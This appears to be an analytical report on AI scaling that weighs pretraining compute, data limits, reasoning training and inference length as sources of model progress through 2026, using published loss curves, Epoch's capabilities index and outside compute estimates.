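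Some of the evidence about Orion supports this explanation. Two of Bloomberg's anonymous sources attributed its weak performance at programming partly to having too little code to train on. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* repeats The Information's report that OpenAI trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1, and that an employee worried that it would come to resemble those older models. OpenAI staff later said publicly that, starting with GPT-4.5, some aspects of their work were limited more by data than by compute. They expected to compensate with a series of small improvements in how much a model learns from each token.

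A speaker at a question session with Google's Gemini team doubted that pretraining data was running out, since Gemini had trained on only part of the available video, according to unofficial notes by an attendee, gdymind. But video may not replace the code and specialist text that Orion reportedly lacked. The shortage seems to have been of particular kinds of good data, and a company with different sources could run into it later.

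### The chips needed for 10^27 FLOP

A full 100-fold step from GPT-4 would also have needed more chips than OpenAI could spare. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* sets out the calculation, mostly with estimates from Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI:

1. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.
2. The newer H100 does about three times as much work. Training with 100 times GPT-4's compute in the same period would therefore take 25,000 × 100 / 3, or roughly 800,000 H100s.
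3. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more.
4. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025.

The figures of 800,000 and 200,000 are for different runs. If GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, then 10^27 is 40 times as much, not 100. At GPT-4's efficiency, it would take about 32 million H100-days:

| H100 chips used | Share of 500,000 | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
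| 200,000 | 40% | about 160 days |
| 250,000 | 50% | about 125 days |
| 330,000 | 66% | about 95 days |
| 500,000 | 100% | about 65 days |

Transformer concludes that the run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The arithmetic above gives closer to four months, and longer if many of the chips were older than the H100. Transformer also cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. On that estimate, the run would have needed all of the remaining 280,000 chips for almost four months, leaving none for experiments.

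The chips also have to work together. Transformer reports that only xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, was thought large enough to hold such a run in one place. Other companies would have had to spread it over several sites, which is less efficient. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, confirmed in the recorded discussion that even GPT-4.5 had needed more than one cluster. ETCentric's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Model Sees Patterns and Thinks Creatively* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to release the model in stages because it had run out of chips.

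The calculation uses leaks and outside estimates, but its conclusion would hold even if the figures were off by a factor of two. It explains why OpenAI didn't follow GPT-4.5 with a much larger model in 2025, but not why GPT-4.5 disappointed people, because OpenAI did find the chips to train it.

You also calculated that a 100-fold larger model every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. A 100-fold increase every three years would require capacity to grow about fivefold each year, which he thought might be feasible.

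### Reasoning training as the better investment

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) brings these constraints together. OpenAI has not published either model's compute, so the title's claim is an inference, though Epoch considers it very likely. If Epoch is right, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor.

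Developers used to put about 100 times more compute into pretraining than into post-training, according to Epoch. Reasoning methods then made post-training so much more productive that Epoch estimates a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which lowers the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The dollar amounts are hypothetical, since Epoch elsewhere expects GPT-4.5 to have cost not much less than Grok 4's $500 million.

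This would substitute a large amount of reinforcement learning for pretraining, but developers can't repeat it in the same way, because it depended on post-training starting at about 1% of the cost.

Epoch also argues that OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get the benefit of both. Reinforcement learning on a larger model requires slower, more expensive experiments, as well as problems to train on that OpenAI may not have had yet. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

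The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since the company's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, it is also unclear how much of that model's compute to count.

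McGrew gave a similar account from his time at OpenAI. Reasoning was new, so developers could quickly apply compute, data and better algorithms that were already available, while a larger pretraining run required a new data centre, which took years. In a post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that pretraining was not dead but waiting for reasoning to "catch up to log-linear returns", the point at which reasoning would also need exponential increases in compute.

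OpenAI said that larger pretraining runs and reasoning complement each other, and that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. This agrees with the experiments on reinforcement learning and base models. It was also a convenient position for OpenAI, because GPT-4.5 was expensive and had just scored below o3-mini in mathematics. If Epoch is right, OpenAI then built its next flagship on a smaller base model.

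### The denials, and who had an interest

Altman replied to the reports with a post that read "There is no wall". He gave no evidence and didn't specify what kind of wall he meant. In a clearer statement reproduced by Marketing AI Institute, another OpenAI employee wrote that the traditional scaling laws still held and that o1 had added inference as a second dimension. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and an author of the original scaling-law paper, said that his company saw no evidence of levelling off. He was more careful than Altman, calling the laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain, and saying that a shortage of data could stop progress.

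Google made the most specific claim in favour of pretraining. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that better pretraining had produced a drastic jump, and that the step from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any his team had seen. His statement is evidence against a general plateau in pretraining, but not much evidence about the return to compute alone, because he didn't separate the effect of a larger run from that of better data and methods.

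Almost everyone who spoke on the record had something to gain. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* notes that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars when Amodei spoke, though it adds that many of the company's safety-minded staff would probably have welcomed a slowdown and said so. Lovely points out that Sutskever's company had much less money than its rivals, so he would benefit if size no longer determined which company led. Vinyals was promoting a new product. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience that inference had its own scaling law, which would help chip sales whether or not pretraining was slowing.

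Given these interests, statements that go against them deserve more weight. OpenAI's admissions that GPT-4.5 was short of data and chips, and was not a replacement for GPT-4o, are more informative than Altman's denial.

### Predictions that can now be checked

Some sceptics went much further than the news reports. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argued in *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that reasoning models would not keep progress anywhere near its previous rate.

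| Source | Prediction | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's anonymous source, via NDTV | OpenAI was unlikely to release Orion before early 2025 | Correct |
| The Obsolete Newsletter | The next generation would improve much less than GPT-4 had | Correct for GPT-4.5, doubtful if reasoning models count |
| The Intrinsic Perspective | OpenAI might never release a GPT-5, and reasoning would matter less than people expected | GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the best models have kept improving steadily on Epoch's index |
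| McGrew, in Sequoia Capital's interview | Progress in reasoning would slow as the easy gains ran out | No slowdown visible on the same index |
| Epoch AI | GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so outside estimates of its compute can test this |
| You, in Transformer | No new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027 | A confirmed run of that size in 2026 would refute it |

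Hoel could still be right that base models alone had stopped improving much, since Epoch's index doesn't measure them separately. Sutskever predicted that pretraining will end but gave no date. By November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, he was saying that more compute and data no longer guaranteed progress. That is a weaker claim than a plateau, and Amodei had already conceded that progress wasn't guaranteed when he declined to call the scaling laws certain.

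## What pretraining losses and run sizes show up to late 2026

When people argued in 2024 and 2025 over whether pretraining had plateaued, OpenAI's staff said that their models' loss was still falling predictably, but they gave no figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures on 22 November 2026 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They were the first series of pretraining losses that a leading laboratory had made public. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on shared limits based on this measure. Because the series covers pretraining alone, outsiders can also compare it with how much the finished models improved.

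### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is another name for the same quantity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, assuming natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of code from its internal codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Private code is less likely than public text to slip into training through copies. Pachocki chose this set because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He concedes that it would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on, and the series begins with GPT-3.5.

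His text gives rounded values for a few models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives more precise values for other OpenAI models. Microsoft also tested MAI-2's base model on OpenAI's set, with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced the result in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduces.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Source |
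|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | IT之家 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | IT之家 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | IT之家 |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | Suleyman, via thezvi |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | OpenAI |

The press values fit Pachocki's. GPT-4o's loss is just below GPT-4's, and thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He also puts GPT-5.5 about level with GPT-4.5. The loss then falls steeply to GPT-6.2 Astra, and is lower still for an internal model that OpenAI had not released by November.

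### Three years with almost the same loss

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, fits two straight lines to the series. The first, up to early 2026, falls by about 0.022 a year. Even this slow average depends heavily on an early drop of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. The fitted line takes more than three and a half years to fall that far.

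The finished models improved a great deal in the same period. Anthropic's chief science officer, who was also the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, made this the centre of his reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He compares it with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 reports these scores:

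| Model | Loss compared with GPT-4o | AECI score | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 | – |
| o1 | about the same | 142.5 | 15.5 |
| o3 | 0.002 lower | 149 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.028 lower | 137 | 10 |

The equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 fit SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built both on the same base model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

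This is good evidence of substitution. o3 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 although its base model was worse at predicting OpenAI's code, so reasoning training and longer answers more than made up for the weaker base. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. As a rough estimate, matching o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o through pretraining alone would have required lowering the loss by about 0.062, which would take nearly three years at 0.022 a year. It could have taken even longer, because GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than GPT-4o, which may have produced some of the 10 points.

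The comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and inference compute, because o1 and o3 had much more of both than GPT-4o. The post-training data and the models' tools also changed. The result also depends on which questions the index includes. GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini by 47 points on short factual questions, so an index with more of those would favour the better base model.

Still, the scores allow a crude comparison of returns. By Epoch's reading of OpenAI's chart, o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and it scored 6.5 points higher. OpenAI's staff described GPT-4.5 as a tenfold step up from GPT-4, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added less per tenfold increase, but each increase took far less compute while reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total.

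A flat curve also doesn't mean that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. If OpenAI kept reusing one base model, the loss would have stayed flat anyway. GPT-4.5 was the main exception before 2026, and its loss did fall.

### What better base models added in 2026

According to Cotra and Denain, the loss fell by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which was 7.1 times as fast as before. Capabilities kept rising, now alongside better pretraining.

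Pachocki thinks better base models made the new capabilities possible. In his view, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. At a loss of about 0.91, GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics followed once losses fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but Pachocki says the "groundbreaking results" began only after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

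If he is right, pretraining and reasoning are complements, since a stronger base model gets more out of the same reasoning training. The mathematics is his best example because OpenAI already had reasoning models throughout that year. But it doesn't prove the point, since OpenAI presumably also improved its reinforcement learning before the breakthrough and could have given the new model more inference compute per problem. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but doubts it shows that the lower loss was the cause, because everything was improving at once.

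For a proper test, OpenAI would need to score two versions of a 2026 base model, one with GPT-4o's post-training and one with o3's, each using as much inference compute as the original model did. Moving from GPT-4o to o3 on the old base added 22 points. If the gap on the new base were larger, pretraining and reasoning would be complements on this scale. Pachocki's post doesn't include this comparison.

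机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Here too, the score could have risen because of better post-training as well as better pretraining. Pooling the two companies' losses wouldn't settle the matter either, because each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

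The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suspects that post-training could substitute for larger pretraining runs to a greater extent than it has so far. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a "superhuman AI researcher" relatively efficiently. The group uses this term to mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human team without any AI.

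They admit that it is unclear to what extent better base models are needed, and they offer no experiment. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, with hardly any change in loss, supports their view. But OpenAI made that gain when reasoning training was new and took little compute to expand, and the curves Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning show performance levelling off when the base model is fixed. It is safer to conclude that today's base models have some unused potential than that they have enough to replace the next round of pretraining.

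### A lasting acceleration or a backlog

The steep fall in 2026 could mean that pretraining research has sped up, or that several years of work reached OpenAI's models at once.

Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He doesn't say how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute.

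gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of the backlog explanation and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Meanwhile, OpenAI had acquired chips that its earlier pretraining runs had not used. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outside estimates put a very large training run at three or four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and scaled up in several overlapping steps.

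gw presents this as the explanation to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it. The older figures support it in two ways. First, GPT-5.5 only returned to about the loss that GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025, so the early part of the 2026 fall recovered ground that OpenAI had already covered once. Second, fast progress wasn't new. The fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took at most about 15 months, which is at least 0.064 a year, or three times METR's average for the whole early period.

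On a straight line from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss falls by about 0.04 a year. If 2026 was mostly a backlog, the loss should return to roughly that rate of decline and be near 0.72 a year later. If pretraining research has permanently sped up to METR's later rate, the loss should be near 0.60 by then. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70 but gives no firm date. The internal model after GPT-6.2 is an early sign of continued progress, but one more model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

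AI tools may have accelerated other parts of development too. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in late 2026 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's progress, while Pachocki's remark about automation concerns pretraining at OpenAI, so both could be right. But if AI tools helped improve both post-training and pretraining, the rise in capabilities in 2026 is even weaker evidence that either one caused it.

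### Possible faults in the measure

The series would be closer to a natural experiment if OpenAI had changed only one thing at a time and measured it consistently. Toby Ord, who estimated the returns to reinforcement learning from OpenAI's charts, worries that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi. Thezvi thinks this is possible but doubts it.

One possible explanation is a change in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI used a tokenizer called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the series may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token contains more information and is harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead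 of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and pretraining would have improved even where the curve is flat.

That would weaken the evidence from the early period, because some of the gains after GPT-4 would come from a better base model. It wouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 if both use the new tokenizer. It also couldn't explain the fall from 0.904 to 0.76 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte when companies use different tokenizers. That would solve this problem too, because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

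OpenAI admits that the set of held-out code is small. Random variation is less of a problem than it may seem, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually difficult passage raises all their losses. A bigger risk is that the code isn't representative. A company that adds more code to its training data will get a lower loss on a code test, even if the model is no better at anything else. Bloomberg's anonymous sources had blamed Orion's weak programming partly on a lack of code, so OpenAI had a reason to add more after GPT-4.5.

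In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different datasets and compared them by benchmark scores, because they decided that comparing losses on one fixed set would not be fair. OpenAI's training data has also changed since 2022, but Pachocki has an additional reason to trust his measure: improvements in it have long gone together with improvements in general ability.

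A low loss doesn't seem to require OpenAI's training data. Microsoft's MAI-2 scored 0.819 with the same tokenizer, which Suleyman puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's recent models did well only because they had picked up the habits of the company's own programmers, MAI-2 should have done much worse. But both companies may have trained on large amounts of similar public code, and a single Microsoft model can't confirm the shape of OpenAI's curve.

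A change of training method could also distort the series. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict something other than the next token, such as several tokens at once. They also give an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, yet it could still be extremely capable.

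The loss also reflects none of the gains from chain of thought, which Pachocki concedes has drastically increased what models can do without reducing their perplexity. This insensitivity makes the loss a poor measure of overall progress, but also makes it possible to compare GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

However, Pachocki notes that new methods can blur the boundary between stages of training. If a developer pretrains a model on solutions written by an older reasoning model, some of the older model's reinforcement learning and inference compute contributes to the new model's lower loss. Progress in reasoning would then appear in the series as progress in pretraining.

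### Why a lower loss doesn't reveal the size of the run

A developer can lower the loss with more compute, but also with better data or methods. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows how hard it is to work backwards. With both exponents at 0.35 and compute divided in the best way between parameters and tokens, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about a third. Pachocki admits that nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. The table applies the formula to the fall from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76:

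| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor, GPT-4.5 | Loss above the floor at 0.76 | Increase in compute with the same data and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.576 | 0.460 | 3.6 times |
| 0.50 | 0.376 | 0.260 | 8 times |
| 0.60 | 0.276 | 0.160 | 23 times |
| 0.65 | 0.226 | 0.110 | 61 times |

A given fall in loss matters more the closer the loss is to its floor. Pachocki likewise expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

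Extrapolating from GPT-4.5 gives a much larger number. Its loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's after what OpenAI's staff called a tenfold step. If every tenfold increase brought the same reduction, lowering the loss from 0.876 to 0.76 would take about 3.4 more of them, or roughly 2,500 times as much compute, far more than OpenAI could have used by 2026.

The two approaches disagree because GPT-4.5 improved less on this measure than the formula predicts. A model has reached a loss of 0.76, so the floor must be lower than that, and at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss lay above the floor. A tenfold increase in compute should have lowered the loss by at least 0.05. The change of tokenizer could have hidden part of the improvement, and Orion's reported shortage of code could have reduced it. Either way, the steep fall in 2026 doesn't show by what factor OpenAI's runs grew.

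Patel and Han tested how much better data and better training recipes can each improve compute efficiency. They took a published recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP of training compute, better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold over the period and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, training with the 2025 recipe and data took about 1/44 of the compute needed to reach the same score with the 2019 versions.

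These runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, and their benchmark scores were noisy. The balance between data and models could be quite different at a frontier laboratory. But even a much smaller gain would make loss an unreliable guide to compute. Better data also complicates the question of substitution, because it can replace part of a larger pretraining run without any reasoning training or extra inference.

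### How large the 2026 runs were

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less.

The company is describing its own models and gives no figure for any one of them. "Most" leaves room for a few larger runs, and the limit applies to single training runs, not to all the experiments that preceded them. Still, outside estimates put GPT-4 at a little over 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released three years earlier. If GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's compute, they used less than half as much as GPT-4.5.

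McCandlish's figure also lets us check Reiner Pope's guess that frontier models have 100 billion active parameters and 200 trillion training tokens. Pretraining such a model would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the limit for most of these models. Those models must have fewer active parameters or fewer training tokens than Pope guessed.

Anthropic therefore improved its models substantially without making most of its training runs very large by 2025 standards. Reasoning training and longer answers probably explain part of the improvement, and better data, better pretraining methods and the use of larger models as teachers may also have contributed. Its pretraining loss fell too, which shows that its base models were also improving and that reasoning wasn't simply replacing pretraining.

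OpenAI's runs may have grown more. Pachocki attributes the fall in loss to both compute and research, and gw's explanation includes several increases in scale after Spud, but neither says how much compute OpenAI used. Josh You of Epoch AI had forecast that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a tenth of that, while OpenAI's pretraining losses aren't enough to tell whether any of its runs reached it.

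## How much of the progress since 2024 came from longer reasoning

If most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, larger training runs can explain only part of the progress since 2024. Longer reasoning could explain much of the rest, but benchmark scores don't separate its effect from the effects of better data, base models and reinforcement learning.

### The change of slope in Epoch's index

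Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Non-reasoning models didn't improve at a steady 6 points a year, so the change of slope may not be entirely an effect of reasoning. In Epoch's table, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. Some of the early flatness may be noise, since Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. Still, progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up at about the time reasoning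 models arrived, possibly because both kinds of model shared better data and methods.

The choice of baseline therefore makes a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 two years later. At 6 points a year, the record would have reached about 142, which leaves 21 points to attribute to the shift to reasoning models. At 11 points a year, it would have reached 152, which leaves 10.

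Epoch's table also includes reasoning models alongside close relatives that lack long reasoning:

| Without long reasoning | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | o1 | 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 |
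| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |

The Qwen pair is the best comparison because Alibaba released both versions on the same day. The two differ by 5.7 points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Adding reasoning to a model gives this kind of jump only once. To keep raising the record for two years, developers had to keep improving something else, possibly the reasoning training, the base model or the amount of reasoning the model can use.

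### Why the slope held steady in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, but the index did not speed up to match. The record rose at 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, and at 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch's intervals for these models extend two or three points on each side, so the difference between the two rates could easily be noise.

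Timing explains much of the mismatch. According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, but most of the drop came after GPT-5.5. The last OpenAI model to set a record in Epoch's table is GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took the record. The index up to summer 2026 therefore barely reflects the capabilities of OpenAI's much better base models.

Better pretraining could also have made up for slower gains from reinforcement learning and kept the index rising at its old rate. This could have happened if the slowdown in reinforcement learning compute that Epoch forecast in 2025 came in early 2026.

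Alternatively, improving the base model may help less when the model already reasons well. GPT-4.5 scored about 9 points above the first version of GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. GPT-5.5's loss was lower than GPT-5.2's by a similar amount, but it scored only 5.4 points higher, even though it presumably also had better reasoning training. That would fit partial substitution, but two pairs of models are too few to distinguish it from a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

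### Ord's split between training and longer outputs

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord tried to directly measure the contribution of longer outputs. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. He assumed that Anthropic had trained the newer model from the older one.

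Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already compared these models. They turned off Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode and attributed its remaining advantage over Sonnet 3.6, about half the total gain, to training. But even without thinking mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote answers about twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's, so part of this advantage came from longer outputs.

Ord corrected for length as follows:

1. Plot Sonnet 3.7's accuracy at several reasoning budgets against the logarithm of its output tokens, and draw a line through the points.
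2. Read off the accuracy this line gives at the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used. The difference from Sonnet 3.6's actual accuracy is the "RL boost", the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length.
3. Attribute the rest of the improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to longer outputs.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer outputs, in points | Share from longer outputs |
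|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics contest) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest outputs had about 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA. A straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, which matters most for the practice contest, so Ord also tried S-shaped curves there. Longer outputs still accounted for most of the gain.

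His figures show how much of the improvement users must pay for with every answer. Because reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use longer outputs, the figures don't show how much Sonnet 3.6 could have gained from them without that training. Longer outputs and training are complements, so the split between them depends on which we count first. Suppose Sonnet 3.6 could have gained 8 points on MATH by using 30 times as many tokens for voting. Counting the extra tokens first would then credit longer outputs with 8 of the 34 points and training with 26.

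Ord acknowledges that RL makes the longer reasoning productive and that he studied only one company's models. He also notes that his comparison can't show the changes between generations of reasoning models, which account for most of the progress since early 2025.

### Larger tasks also take more compute

Inference compute per task can rise without a model reasoning longer about the same problem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argued in February 2026 that models also use more compute because they complete tasks that would take a person longer. The post therefore recommends looking at the cost of the AI's work as a share of what a human would charge for the same task.

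Suppose people charge $100 an hour, and an old model can do one-hour tasks for $2. Here are two possible successors:

| Model | Time a person needs | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $2 | 2% |
| Successor A | 4 hours | $400 | $8 | 2% |
| Successor B | 4 hours | $400 | $80 | 20% |

Successor A costs four times as much per task because its tasks are four times as large. Developers could repeat this improvement many times without making AI less competitive. Successor B costs 40 times as much per task, with a factor of 4 from larger tasks and a factor of 10 from heavier use of inference. If the next model repeats that tenfold increase, its work will cost twice the human price.

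Redwood Research suspects that progress during 2025 was mostly like successor A's, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but its post illustrates this with invented data. The post's objection applies to using Ord's result to explain later progress, when models moved on to much longer work, but not to his split itself. He gave both models the same problems, so the extra tokens can't have come from larger tasks.

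The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared token use with human working time on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Tasks that take a person one minute used thousands of tokens, one-hour tasks used millions and one-week tasks used billions.

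If a task that takes a person an hour uses 1,000 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute, the larger task explains a factor of 60, and using more tokens per minute of human work explains the remaining factor of about 17. On these figures, Redwood Research is right that task size matters a lot, but wrong to expect cost to rise only in proportion to it. The figures are very rough, however, and if the increase were from 5,000 tokens to 1 million, the remaining factor would be only about 3. Cost also probably rises more slowly than the token count, because long tasks require a model to reread earlier text many times, and developers usually charge much less for that than for writing new text.

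### Newer models with the same token budget

A more direct test gives successive models the same tasks and plots each model's score against its budget. METR (2026) distinguishes several measures that can be read from these curves, including the score at a fixed budget, the budget needed for a fixed score, and the gain from a larger budget. Suppose a model's score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and its successor scores 10 points higher at every budget. The successor then needs about a third as many tokens to reach any given score. On a straight stretch of the curve, "better at equal compute" and "more efficient" therefore describe the same improvement. They differ once the older model's curve flattens, because the successor can then reach scores that the older model can't reach at any budget.

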